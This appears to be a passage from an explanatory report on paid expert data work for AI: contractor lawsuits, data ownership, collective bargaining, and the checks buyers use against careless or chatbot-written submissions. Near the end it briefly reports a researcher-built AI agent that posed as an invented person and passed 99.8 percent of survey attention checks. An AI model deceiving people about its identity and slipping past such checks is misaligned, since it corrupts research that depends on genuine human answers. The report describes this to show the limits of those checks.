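Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million without admitting liability, and the court granted preliminary approval, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*, by the employment law firm King & Siegel. The settlement covers people who lived in California while doing this work between December 2020 and February 2026, whether for Scale, for the related company Smart Ecosystem, or through the staffing firm HireArt. Contractors in other states get nothing from it. Because the case ended before trial, no court decided whether the workers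 were employees.

Federal regulators also investigated Scale, HireArt and the freelance marketplace Upwork for possible wage law violations. They dropped the case in 2025, when the Trump administration was loosening enforcement on contract work, according to Gazetteer SF. Private suits have continued. In July 2026, the law firm Kaufman Dolowich noted that claims against a start-up described as Meta-owned were pending in California state court, and a partner at the firm expected more claims.

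The main case against Mercor, which began in Texas in May 2026, alleges that the company misclassified more than 30,000 workers to avoid payroll taxes and benefits (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the case to arbitration (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). Arbitration agreements often require each worker to bring a claim alone, and the US Supreme Court has upheld such terms for employees. If Mercor's workers have to arbitrate alone, a contractor with a $2,000 claim might struggle to find a lawyer.

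Winning employee status would help with minimum wages, overtime and expenses. It wouldn't automatically bring a right to unionise, because federal labour law has its own test of who is an employee. It could also weaken a worker's claim to the data, since an employer usually owns what its employees create.

#### Suits over the Mercor data breach

Contractors give vendors more than finished tasks. In March 2026, intruders broke into Mercor's systems, reportedly through a weakness connected to LiteLLM, an open-source program that links software to AI models. They reportedly took several terabytes of data, according to *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing Mercor.

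One of the first suits against Mercor, filed on 1 April, claimed that the data breach had exposed the personal data of more than 40,000 people (Claim Depot, *Mercor class action alleges AI startup failed to protect data*). By late April there were at least seven proposed class actions. The exposed material allegedly included recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of contractors' computers. PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* reports that plaintiffs also accused Mercor of sharing its computer monitoring with clients and using recorded interviews to train AI models. If the interviews were used this way, some applicants supplied training data without pay before they were hired.

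These were allegations in newly filed cases, and the April reports describe no rulings or settlements. One suit also seeks to hold LiteLLM, the security audit firm Delve and others liable, so any damages might not come from Mercor alone (Newsham and Rollet, 2026, *Mercor hit with 5 contractor lawsuits in a week over data breach*).

SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits* reports that Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach. Contractors on Meta's projects could therefore lose both privacy and working hours because of a security failure they did not cause.

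### What can strengthen a seller

Rare expertise gives a worker the clearest advantage in bargaining. If a novice who produces 50 replaces one of the two identical workers, and the AI is 1.2 times as good as the best record, the expert's records produce an AI of quality 120 and the novice's produce one of quality 60. Without the expert, the employer gets 60 from each of the two positions instead of 120. Her agreement is therefore worth 120 to the employer, and she earns 60 by bargaining alone. The novice earns nothing, because adding the novice's records to the expert's doesn't improve the AI.

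If they formed a union and split its 120 equally, the expert would again get 60, so she would have no financial reason to join, though the novice would need her to. If the union instead gave her 80 and the novice 40, both would earn more than by selling separately, but they would have to agree on that split. Cullen and colleagues mention such friction between high-skilled and low-skilled members as a serious practical problem.

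Buyers of commissioned data also seem to pay more for rare expertise. EconoTimes found work advertised at $400 an hour for civil rights attorneys. But these workers have an advantage only until the buyer finds more suitable people or has bought enough of what they know.

Sellers have more bargaining power when the buyer continues to need them. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas distinguish a dataset, which is a finished collection, from a stream, which buyers pay to keep receiving. A tax specialist who updates a set of rubrics each time the law changes can threaten to stop, but not if she has already handed over everything. If the buyer would accept a two-year license instead of full ownership, she could also renegotiate when it expired. Most contractors can't propose such terms because the vendor presents a standard contract.

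### Who owns a record of work

American copyright law makes an employer the author of work that employees create as part of their jobs. A contractor starts out owning what she writes, unless it is one of certain kinds of commissioned work and both sides agree in writing that the exception applies. Those kinds include tests and their answer material, which might cover some rubrics. Vendors can avoid the question by having contractors sign over all their rights.

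Copyright doesn't protect methods of working or bare facts, such as when an employee clicked a button. The employer controls records of those facts mainly because it owns the computer and stores the logs. A banker can take her general skill to a new job, but she usually can't stop her old employer from using lawful recordings of her work. Under California privacy law, employees can ask to see or delete some personal data, subject to exceptions, but they have no general right to be paid for its use in training.

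European countries vary more on copyright. An employer normally controls the economic rights in software that its employees write, while in Germany employees keep authorship of their work and grant their employer rights to use it. A company that invests in assembling a database can have a separate right in the collection. None of these rules gives workers general ownership of records about them.

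Data protection law limits what employers can do with the records. A European employer needs a lawful reason to process personal data and can't freely reuse it for an unrelated purpose. Regulators doubt that employees can freely consent, because refusing may put their jobs at risk. But these rights belong to individuals, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out that the law provides no mechanism for using them collectively.

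German workplace law gives employees something closer to a joint refusal. Where they have elected a works council, the employer generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. The rule covers employees whether or not they belong to a union. A works council can't call a strike, and if talks fail, a conciliation board can impose a settlement. Still, an employer that wanted to copy Meta's keystroke programme in a German office with a works council would have to negotiate first.

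#### Laws passed and proposed by late 2026

New laws have dealt mainly with likenesses, layoffs and employment status. Since January 2025, California law has limited contract terms that let a company use a digital replica in place of a performer's own work. Such a term can be unenforceable if it doesn't describe the intended uses and the performer had neither a lawyer nor a union in the negotiations. The law protects a performer's voice or face but doesn't cover professional expertise, such as how a lawyer analyses a lease.

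A Connecticut law that took effect in October 2026 requires employers to disclose whether AI contributed to large layoffs. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes this law and a California bill that was then awaiting the governor's signature. The bill would stop employers from relying on AI alone to fire or discipline people and would require notices about workers' data rights. The governor had vetoed a similar bill in 2025. As Mills describes them, neither measure would give workers ownership of their records.

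A bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in July 2025 went further and would have let people sue companies that trained AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent. This would have been a form of individual ownership, with the same weakness as in the two-worker example.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to adopt a presumption of employment for people whose work a digital platform controls. It also restricts platforms from recording certain information, including private conversations. The directive could cover data vendors that assign and monitor work through software, depending on the facts and national law.

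Employees in China have doctored the skill files their employers asked for. The country's draft rules on digital humans divide responsibility among technology providers, service providers, users and distributors, but *When workers become ‘skills’* argues that lawmakers still need to clarify who owns knowledge drawn from workers.

### What groups have won

#### Actors

SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, won detailed rules on digital replicas after a 118-day strike in 2023. The rules covered performers, including background actors, working under the union's main film and television contract.

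To make a replica with an actor's participation, a studio needed the actor's consent and had to describe how it planned to use the replica. If it then used the replica in the same production, it owed a principal actor pay for the days they would otherwise have worked. Building a recognisable replica from existing footage generally required consent too, but the contract set no minimum price, so actors had to negotiate individually. If a studio planned to use a wholly synthetic performer in a role that a human would have played, it had to notify the union and bargain.

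The contract left open whether studios could train AI on existing performances. Its strongest protections were for identifiable people. A studio that wants a replica of a particular star can get consent only from that star. If it instead trained a model on thousands of performances to learn acting in general, it would depend much less on any one actor's permission.

The union's 2025 agreement with video game companies also gave performers collective leverage. During a strike, they can suspend their consent for companies to generate new material from their replicas. Without this right, a company could keep using a striking actor's replica to produce new lines.

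#### Journalists

Journalists at *Le Monde* receive a quarter of its AI licensing revenue. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas attribute this to union leverage, but French law also helped. It entitles journalists to an appropriate and fair share of what publishers earn when online services reuse press articles.

The agreement covers one newspaper and doesn't guarantee a sum. If a licence brought in €4 million a year and 500 journalists shared a quarter of it equally, each would receive €2,000 a year, a welcome bonus but not much protection for someone whose job disappears. Most data contractors couldn't copy the arrangement, because vendors sell the contractors' rubrics once and have no later revenue to share.

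#### Data workers

Data workers have won smaller and less secure gains. In early 2023, people who rated Google's search results through the contractor Appen got a raise to about $14 an hour after campaigning with the Alphabet Workers Union, though they had no formal union contract. Their work still depended on Appen keeping Google as a customer. About a year later, Google ended its agreement with Appen, and thousands of people stood to lose that work. Google described the decision as part of a wider review of its suppliers, so it isn't clear that the campaign contributed to it.

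Kenyan workers founded the Data Labelers Association in January 2025 to campaign for better pay, proper contracts and mental-health support. Workers from different vendors can join, which helps them compare conditions that each vendor would prefer to keep private. But joining doesn't oblige any vendor to negotiate, and AI developers can move simple labelling to another country.

#### A proposal for bargaining over information

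*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, June 2025) proposes a system that could include people who don't share an employer. Journalists, researchers, artists and other information producers would appoint trusted intermediaries to negotiate with AI companies. The intermediaries could bargain over permitted uses, reporting and future payments as well as an initial price. Consumers and communities could form similar groups for the data they generate.

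Competition tends to push the price of a product towards the cost of making one more unit, which for a file is almost nothing. At that price, producers can't recover what they spent on the original. Copyright, secrecy and the effort of extracting useful ideas from a text have kept prices above zero, but AI makes the extraction much easier. Vincent and colleagues therefore expect the gains to go to a few companies unless producers can bargain as groups.

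They want governments to issue antitrust "safe harbours", which are rules that define what kinds of joint bargaining are legal. Researchers would develop better ways to estimate how much particular data contributes to a model. Producers would have to stop AI companies from getting the same material in other ways, such as scraping a website, or the companies would have little reason to negotiate. In return, the companies might receive better data from people with a stake in the results.

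Vincent and colleagues consider regulation and openly available models as alternatives. They think regulation would be slow, hard to coordinate between countries and vulnerable to lobbying. Open models might spread power more widely, but the best models could remain closed, and profiting from open ones still takes capital.

This is still a proposal, and nobody has won better terms under it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy*, its summary page, calls the approach "not a cure-all". It seems best suited to archives and other material that already exists. A lawyer who writes a new lease problem is paid for her hours before anyone can copy the file. She would gain from a group that could set a minimum rate or keep some rights in the finished work, but antitrust law exists partly to stop sellers from fixing prices. A safe harbour broad enough to help her could also let well-paid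 professions overcharge.

### When a joint refusal fails

A group can bargain only over what the buyer can't get elsewhere. If the two identical workers both refuse to sell their records but a third person sells equivalent ones, the employer can build the same AI of quality 120 without them. A union with 99 percent of a profession could still fail if the remaining 1 percent could supply enough data. The danger is greater for data that crosses borders easily. American lawyers face fewer foreign competitors on questions of American law than programmers do on questions about code.

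Synthetic data, which AI systems generate, can weaken a group's bargaining position even if no rival is selling data. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas write that companies can partly replace human data by spending more on computing, although synthetic data doesn't fully capture unusual cases and new fields. If the employer could use synthetic data to build an AI of quality 90, it would still get 180 from the two workers' positions without a deal. Their agreement would add only 60, and half of that, split between them, would give each worker 15 instead of 60.

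A group with unusual knowledge can hold out longer, since synthetic data is least useful for the cases that few people understand. But a high price encourages the buyer to look for substitutes, so a union that asks for too much may win its members only a few good years.

Even a successful agreement may do little for people outside it. An experienced support agent could receive a share of the savings from an AI assistant trained on her chats, while an applicant never gets a job because the assistant has reduced hiring. The applicant produced none of the data and has no claim to the payment. Future workers have no vote on whether current members should sell their data. A union could negotiate for training places or put part of the revenue into a fund for new entrants, but its members would have to accept less.

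### When payment increases displacement

Paying people for their data can also change what the buyer wants from them. In *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026) model a platform that sells both creators' work and AI-generated work, as stock photography sites such as Shutterstock do. The platform trains its AI on the creators' work and sets the prices of both products.

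Two creators, one better than the other, each have a cost of staying on the platform. A creator who leaves takes her training data with her. Customers have different tastes, and can either buy from a creator whose style is close to what they want or use the AI to get an exact match.

When the platform doesn't pay for training data, creators stay only if they sell enough of their own work. The platform prefers to sell AI output because it keeps all of that revenue. But if it priced the weaker creator's work too high to sell, she would leave and the AI would get worse, so it keeps her price low enough that she still makes some sales.

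If the platform has to share AI revenue with creators, that income can be enough for the weaker creator to stay even if she sells nothing. The platform then raises the price of creators' work and sends more customers to the AI. The table shows an invented case with 1,000 customers. The customers whose tastes are closest to a creator's work value it at $8 for the stronger creator and $6 for the weaker one, and all customers value the AI's output at $7. Creators receive half the revenue from their own sales, and the weaker creator needs $250 to stay. When the platform has to share AI revenue, the two creators also receive half of it, split equally.

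| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of creators' work | $5.00 | $7.50 |
| Price of AI output | $7.00 | $7.00 |
| Weaker creator's sales | 100 | 0 |
| Stronger creator's sales | 300 | 50 |
| AI sales | 600 | 950 |
| Weaker creator's income | $250 | $1,663 |
| Stronger creator's income | $750 | $1,850 |
| Revenue the platform keeps | $5,200 | $3,513 |

The AI's quality and cost are the same whether or not the platform must pay creators for their data. When it must pay, the weaker creator loses all her sales but earns more than six times as much, so displacement in this model does not mean lost income. Creators gain from the requirement to pay, while customers and the platform lose. As the AI improves, the platform keeps raising the price of creators' work until the AI serves the whole market and creators earn only from their data.

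The result holds only if the platform's AI can earn nothing without creators' data, creators can take that data away when they leave, and the platform controls the price of their work. The AI must also be fairly easy to use, because customers go back to creators if getting what they want from it takes too much effort.

Whether a displaced creator stays on the platform also depends on how the money is divided. With equal shares, she can stay even if her work contributes little to the AI. If the platform pays creators according to their contributions, Luo and colleagues find that the weaker one may earn too little to stay, at least when her work is much less useful for training.

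Most experts who make training data don't meet these conditions. A property lawyer sells her advice through her law firm, and the AI developer doesn't set the price of that advice. She also can't take back a rubric after selling the rights. An employee's records usually stay with the employer when she leaves, so the employer doesn't have to keep giving her work to retain the data.

The model fits better where the same company sells people's work and needs a continuing supply of their data. One example is a freelance marketplace that trains an AI on its members' projects under a licence they can withdraw. Requiring the marketplace to pay for that data could raise members' incomes but leave them with fewer clients. A translator who still wanted to translate would have reason to negotiate over how the site sets prices and assigns jobs, as well as over her share of the AI revenue.

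## Careless data and the checks buyers use against it

After agreeing on a price with a lawyer or a union, a buyer of expert data still has to check whether the data is any good. Suppose the rubric for the shop owner's lease problem gives no points for asking whether she personally guaranteed the rent. If she did, the landlord could come after her savings once the shop closes. A memo that ignores the guarantee could get full marks and still be terrible advice.

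The buyer can't tell from the file why the lawyer who submitted the rubric left out guarantees. She may not have thought of them, or she may have been rushing to the next task. She may have had a chatbot write the rubric without reading the lease herself. Or she may have left them out on purpose, to avoid teaching a model something that clients still pay her for.

The cause determines what will help. A second lawyer might catch an honest mistake, and a different pay scheme might slow down a lawyer who rushes, but neither does much about a lawyer who deliberately withholds the point.

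*Classification with Strategically Withheld Data* (Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in American college admissions. An applicant who takes both standard entrance tests can report only the better score, and the college can't distinguish her from someone who took only one. If everybody took both tests, the college could reject any application with a score missing. Buyers of expert data can't use a rule like that, because every honest rubric leaves something out.

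### Pay that rewards speed

A hypothetical task pays a flat $150 if the work is approved. A careful contractor spends two hours on each task and gets 95 percent approved, so she averages about $71 an hour. If she spends only one hour, reviewers approve 70 percent, but her average rises to $105. She earns more by rushing as long as the approval rate stays above 47.5 percent, and few reviewers will reject more than half of what they see.

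A vendor can drop people whose work is often sloppy, but that threat matters little to workers on a project that may end within days, as Katya's did. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but rewards working slowly, so vendors add time limits. If software stops paying when a task runs over its limit, as the lawsuit against Scale alleged, an hourly rate works much like a flat fee per task.

Careless work can raise the cost of usable data. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers asked 41 crowd workers to decide whether "they" in a piece of text meant one person or several. They discarded 23 workers' answers because of inattention and poor quality but still had to pay all 41, which raised the cost from $40.98 per 100 answers to $93.33 per 100 usable ones. Answers from local students cost $68.75 per 100. The students were right 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 68.5 percent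 for the crowd workers who called themselves experts in English, although the student group was too small to rule out chance.

### Pay for defeating a model

As models improve, developers need problems that the models still get wrong. But a model can be marked wrong because the question is hard or because the official answer is incorrect, so a buyer that pays for every question the model misses pays for faulty questions as well as hard ones.

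The best-documented example is Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 academic questions from Scale and the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500, and anyone with an accepted question could become a co-author. Contributors first put each question to several leading models, and only questions the models failed went on to human reviewers. According to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the paper, contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got past the models.

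This filter concentrates mistakes. Suppose 5 percent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, and the models were marked wrong on all of those for giving a different one. The 13,000 survivors would then include 3,500 bad questions, or 27 percent. With better models the share would be higher. If they had answered more of the sound questions correctly, so that only 7,000 questions survived, half the survivors would have been bad. This can happen even if every contributor is honest, but a contributor who wants a prize can also keep adjusting a question until the models fail it.

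Reviewers with graduate degrees were supposed to remove bad questions. But *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers did not require them to fully check a solution if that would take more than five minutes. Many of the questions would take a specialist much longer.

#### The audit and the corrections

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its software compared the official answers with published research, and human experts then examined a sample of 150 questions. About 29 percent had answers that were wrong or misleading according to the literature (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). Given the sample size, the true figure could plausibly be between 22 and 37 percent.

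The official answer to one question, about the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, was oganesson, a synthetic element of which physicists have made only a handful of atoms. Chemists expect it to be solid at room temperature and fairly reactive, so it arguably shouldn't count as a noble gas. A model that gave a sensible answer would have been marked wrong, and the question would have gone on to the reviewers.

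The organisers responded with their own checks. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with the official answer on 15.4 percent of questions overall and about 18 percent in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25 percent if one dissenting reviewer is enough to count a question as disputed. These figures measure disagreement among experts, while FutureHouse looked for conflicts with published research, so they needn't match FutureHouse's results. Even 15.4 percent is high for an exam on which the best models scored below 10 percent at release.

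A larger revision came from the Chinese company Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Not all of the other 1,832 official answers were wrong. Some repairs changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score, and many of the unsettled questions came from fields such as the humanities, where answers are harder to verify.

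OpenAI's GPT-5.2's score rose from 14 to 52 percent on questions whose wording or answer the team had corrected, and other models gained about 30 to 40 points. Mistakes had caused much of those questions' apparent difficulty. Some of the gain may be artificial, because the team also used models to check questions and suggest repairs. This could have biased the corrected answers towards those that models tend to produce, although human experts made the final decisions.

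A buyer can avoid much of this by requiring a second expert to reach the official answer without having seen it. For *GPQA* (Rein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier test of graduate-level science, question writers earned bonuses when other specialists answered correctly and when skilled people from outside the field did not. The specialists still got only 65 percent right, so someone still had to sort out many doubtful questions. This check also requires paying several people to work on every question.

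### Answers written by AI

A contractor who pastes in a chatbot's answer charges an expert's rate for something the buyer could have generated for a few cents. The buyer also gets the chatbot's blind spots in data it bought to correct blind spots like these.

In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They estimated from keystroke records and a text classifier that 33 to 46 percent of the workers had used a language model. The study was small, and summarising is a task especially well suited to chatbots.

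*Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, by the same researchers and several colleagues, tested ways to keep workers from using language models. About 30 percent of workers used one when the instructions didn't mention the subject. Asking them not to and blocking copy and paste reduced this by about half. But workers asked not to use a model left more essential information out of their summaries, so a buyer who bans chatbots may get more authentic but worse answers.

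The habit seems to have lasted. In a study that Zhang, Xu and Alvero published in 2025, 34 percent of participants from a popular research platform said they had used a language model to help answer open-ended survey questions. That figure includes anyone who had ever done so, so the share of AI-written answers could be much lower. But some participants probably didn't admit it.

None of these studies measured lawyers or doctors on long projects. A professional with a licence and a good hourly rate has more to lose if she is caught using a chatbot, and a chatbot helps less with problems chosen because chatbots fail at them. But if she is paid a flat fee, a chatbot could save her hours on each task, compared with minutes for a crowd worker.

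Using AI is not always careless. The professionals behind ByteDance's *Xpertbench* openly reworked rubrics that a model had drafted. In *Economics of Sourcing Human Data*, Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) likewise accept AI as a tool but object to people using it instead of engaging with the task. Buyers often can't tell from the final text which way a worker used it.

### Higher pay and effort

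Buyers who get bad data often offer more money, but Santy and colleagues argue that relying on pay can backfire. People who enjoy a task may start to see it as something they do only for money, and then do just enough to get paid. When quality drops, the buyer raises pay and tightens its controls, and the workers feel even less responsible for the result. Eventually they look for shortcuts such as chatbots.

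The psychological evidence that Santy and colleagues cite includes a 1973 experiment with preschool children who liked drawing. Some were promised a reward for drawing and received it. Once the rewards stopped, these children spent less of their free time drawing than the others did. Judges also rated their drawings as slightly worse than those of children who had expected nothing. Santy and colleagues add that volunteers on sites such as Wikipedia produce some of the best human data without pay.

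This is weak evidence about lawyers who answer an advertisement for paid work. They never did the work as a hobby, many need the income, and nobody writes nearly as many rubrics about commercial leases for fun as a developer wants. The argument is more convincing for tasks that people already care about, such as a doctor's advice on warning signs, and for vendors that split interesting work into small, repetitive pieces.

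Experiments with paid workers suggest that the quality of work depends more on what the buyer pays for than on how much they pay. In a 2009 study by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, people on Mechanical Turk who earned more per task completed more tasks but were no more accurate. In a 2015 paper, Ho and colleagues found that bonuses for good results improved quality on tasks where extra effort makes a difference, such as proofreading. To pay such bonuses, a buyer needs a way to recognise good work.

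### Hidden tests

The buyer can mix in tasks to which it already knows the answer. In an invented project, each task has a 5 percent chance of being a hidden test, and a careless worker spoils 20 percent of her tasks at random. The chance that any given task is both a test and spoiled is 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 percent. Over 100 tasks, the chance that she fails at least one test is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

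Careful workers fail tests too. A worker who makes honest mistakes on 3 percent of tasks has a 14 percent chance of failing at least one test in 100 tasks. A vendor that dismisses people after a single failure will therefore lose about one in seven of its careful workers. Waiting for a second failure protects them but catches fewer careless workers, unless the vendor also judges people over more tasks.

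| Worker | Fails at least one test in 100 tasks | Fails at least two in 100 | Fails at least two in 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoils 20 percent of tasks | 63% | 26% | 80% |
| Makes mistakes on 3 percent | 14% | 1% | 8% |

These figures assume that workers can't recognise the tests. If the careless worker spots half of them and takes care with those, her chance of failing at least one test in 100 tasks drops from 63 to 39 percent. Vendors that use the same tests for months make them easy to spot, because contractors talk to one another.

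Hidden tests suit quick judgements, such as choosing between two answers. They are expensive for a package like the lease problem, because for each test the buyer must pay the lawyer's $600 fee and prepare a trusted answer. A contractor may also complete only four such packages before the project ends, so a careless contractor would have about a 4 percent chance of failing a test.

#### Choosing the questions and writing the contract

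*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that a test question should have a nearly certain correct answer and look like ordinary work. The conclusion draws on a model in which a company can check only some of a worker's answers and pays a bonus if the results are good enough. In the paper's experiments, such questions showed more accurately how people were working than the usual attention checks, which tell the reader to pick a particular option.

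*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) shows how researchers find test questions with near-certain answers. Crowd workers had to sort quotations from interviews about vaccination by theme. The researchers tested them with four quotations whose labels people had strongly agreed on in an earlier round. One, in which a speaker described encouraging her children to vaccinate their own, belonged under "Family & Friends".

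A worker who gets an easy test question wrong probably isn't reading, but a right answer is little evidence of her judgement on harder quotations. Such tests are even more limited for experts, since developers hire them for cases where the answer isn't obvious. A lawyer could pass every test on the notice period and still leave guarantees out of her own rubrics.

The form of the bonus matters as well. In *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), Liu and colleagues compare an all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises steadily with the worker's score. They calculate how much is lost because the company can't observe effort directly. If n is the number of answers the company checks, and n is large, the loss shrinks in proportion to

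1 / √(n log n) for the all-or-nothing bonus, and 1 / n for steadily rising pay.

Going from 100 checked answers to 400 therefore cuts the loss by a little more than half in the first case and by three-quarters in the second. The all-or-nothing bonus improves slowly because workers can ease off slightly, and a slight drop in quality is hard to distinguish from bad luck. The formulas describe how fast each scheme improves, so they don't show which is better for a company that can afford to check only ten answers.

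### Second opinions

A buyer who has no known answers to check against can give the same task to several people and take the majority answer. If three workers are each right 80 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time, at three times the cost. The benefit shrinks if the workers tend to make the same mistakes, as three lawyers would if they had all learned from a textbook that leaves out guarantees.

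Experts also disagree even when they are careful. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, two experts classified the sentiment of 210 Reddit posts and agreed on 124 of them, or 59 percent. They would have agreed on about 38 percent by chance. A buyer who docked pay for every disagreement would have penalized at least one careful expert on each of the other 86 posts.

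A buyer can instead have a more senior expert review each submission. Reviewers are most reliable on flaws that anyone can identify. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts reviewed 85 exam questions. They agreed fairly well on which ones had negative wording, a common source of confusion. When they classified the kind of thinking each question required, all three agreed on only 11 questions, and on 17 they gave three different answers. They also rated how well each question matched the aims of the course, and all three gave the same rating to only one question.

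A reviewer who earns a flat fee per review has the same reason to rush as the person who wrote the rubric. A reviewer from the same profession may also share the writer's interest in keeping certain things out of the data. And a reviewer who reads a finished rubric tends to check the items already in it. Asking her to write her own list first would make gaps easier to see, but the buyer would then pay for most of the work twice.

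### Paying people to agree

Economists and computer scientists have looked for ways to reward honest judgements when nobody knows the right answer. The usual approach is peer prediction, which scores one worker's answer against another's. Paying only for agreement would fail, because two workers could approve everything and always match.

*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), by Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh, proposes a solution for yes-or-no questions. Each worker answers one task that a partner also answers, plus several that the partner doesn't see. The payment for the shared task is

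V × (A − B), where B = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

A is 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't. V is the stake in dollars. p₁ and p₂ are the shares of "yes" answers the two workers gave on their separate tasks, so B is how often their answers would match if they were unrelated to the task. The workers earn money only if they agree more often on the same task than on unrelated ones.

Suppose two doctors judge whether a chatbot's medical answers are safe, with a stake of $10. On their separate tasks, one says "safe" 80 percent of the time and the other 70 percent. B, the chance that their judgments on separate tasks match, is then 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. If they agree on the shared answer, each gets $3.80. If they disagree, each loses $6.20, which the vendor would take from a base payment. Doctors who approve everything always match, but B is also 1, so they earn nothing extra.

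Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that honest, full effort is an equilibrium under this rule and that no other equilibrium pays workers more. The proof assumes that workers do better than chance, that the tasks are similar, and that workers can coordinate only on what they learn by doing the work. In real tasks, workers can usually coordinate on something else, such as the length of the answer.

The next table shows the average payment from the same $10 stake. Half the chatbot's answers are safe and half are long, but length is unrelated to safety. A careful doctor is right 80 percent of the time.

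| What the two doctors do | Agree on the same task | Agree on unrelated tasks | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judge carefully | 68% | 50% | $1.80 |
| One judges carefully, the other guesses | 50% | 50% | $0 |
| Both always say "safe" | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Both call the long answers safe | 100% | 50% | $5.00 |

Calling long answers safe takes a few seconds and pays almost three times as much as careful work. The doctors can do this without conspiring, since each may notice that long answers look thorough and expect other busy people to think so too. If both paste the question into the same chatbot, they will also match very often and be paid well for it.

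Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) showed that peer prediction in general is vulnerable to shared signals that workers can observe with little effort. Under their assumptions, a buyer that can check some answers itself needs fewer checks if it relies on them alone than if it also uses peer prediction.

Workers who withhold what they know can defeat the scheme in the same way. If most lawyers mark memos as complete when they don't mention guarantees, an honest lawyer who marks them as incomplete will disagree with her partners and lose money. A payment rule that relies on other workers' answers can't reward her for knowing something the others don't know or won't say.

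### Screening software and monitored screens

Software can reject a rubric with missing fields, a memo that cites a non-existent case or a six-hour task that someone finished in 20 minutes. It can also flag text that looks AI-written, but how often those flags are right depends on how many submissions are AI-written. A hypothetical detector might catch 80 percent of AI-written submissions and wrongly flag 5 percent of human-written ones. If 300 of 1,000 submissions are AI-written, it flags 240 of them and 35 human-written ones, so about one flag in eight is wrong. If only 50 are AI-written, it flags 40 of them and about 48 human-written ones, so more than half the flags are wrong.

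Non-native English speakers face a higher risk of being falsely accused of using AI. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on English essays by non-native speakers, and the detectors labelled an average of 61 percent of them as AI-written. Those detectors are now old, but the language models whose text detectors have to recognise have also improved.

Attention checks no longer reliably keep out automated answers. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Sean Westwood describes an AI agent he built that answered surveys as an invented person and passed 99.8 percent of standard attention checks. The result shows that bots can pass these checks, but not how many paid respondents are bots.

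Some vendors therefore monitor the contractor's computer, as Katya had to allow before she started. Screenshots and activity logs can show that somebody pasted in a long answer from a chatbot or claimed an hour without touching the keyboard, but not what a contractor looked up on her phone. The software may also record a lawyer as idle while she studies a lease for ten minutes, and it can't detect whether she left her best idea out of what she typed.

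Monitoring also creates risks for workers and for the data. The Mercor breach allegedly exposed contractors' screenshots, and people who feel watched may follow instructions they know are wrong. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) studied three data-work platforms in Venezuela and an outsourcing company in Argentina, reading 210 instruction documents and interviewing 55 workers, managers and clients. Workers were subject to surveillance tools and performance scores, and poverty and dependence on the job left them little choice but to obey instructions without question.

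Well-paid American professionals are freer to object, but they have a similar reason to keep quiet if the vendor scores them on following the guidelines. A lawyer who notices that the buyer's template has no place for guarantees may have to spend unpaid time explaining why it should. If she fills in the template as it stands, the reviewer approves it, so the buyer's own checks help preserve an omission that the buyer introduced.

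### Which checks catch which cause

Buyers usually combine several checks, because each one misses something. The table shows roughly what a buyer can expect.

| Check | Honest error | Haste | AI-written answer | Deliberate withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Often | Often | Only where the AI gets the test wrong | Only if a test covers the hidden point |
| Repeated labelling | Yes, unless others make the same error | Often | Poor if several people use the same model | Poor if several people hide the same thing |
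| Expert review | Often | Often | Sometimes | Only if the reviewer knows the point and raises it |
| Peer prediction | Discourages errors that peers don't share | Discourages guessing | May reward it | May reward it if peers do the same |
| Automatic screening | Catches errors of form | Catches implausibly fast work | Sometimes, with false alarms | Rarely |
| Screen monitoring | Rarely | Often | Only on the monitored computer | Rarely |

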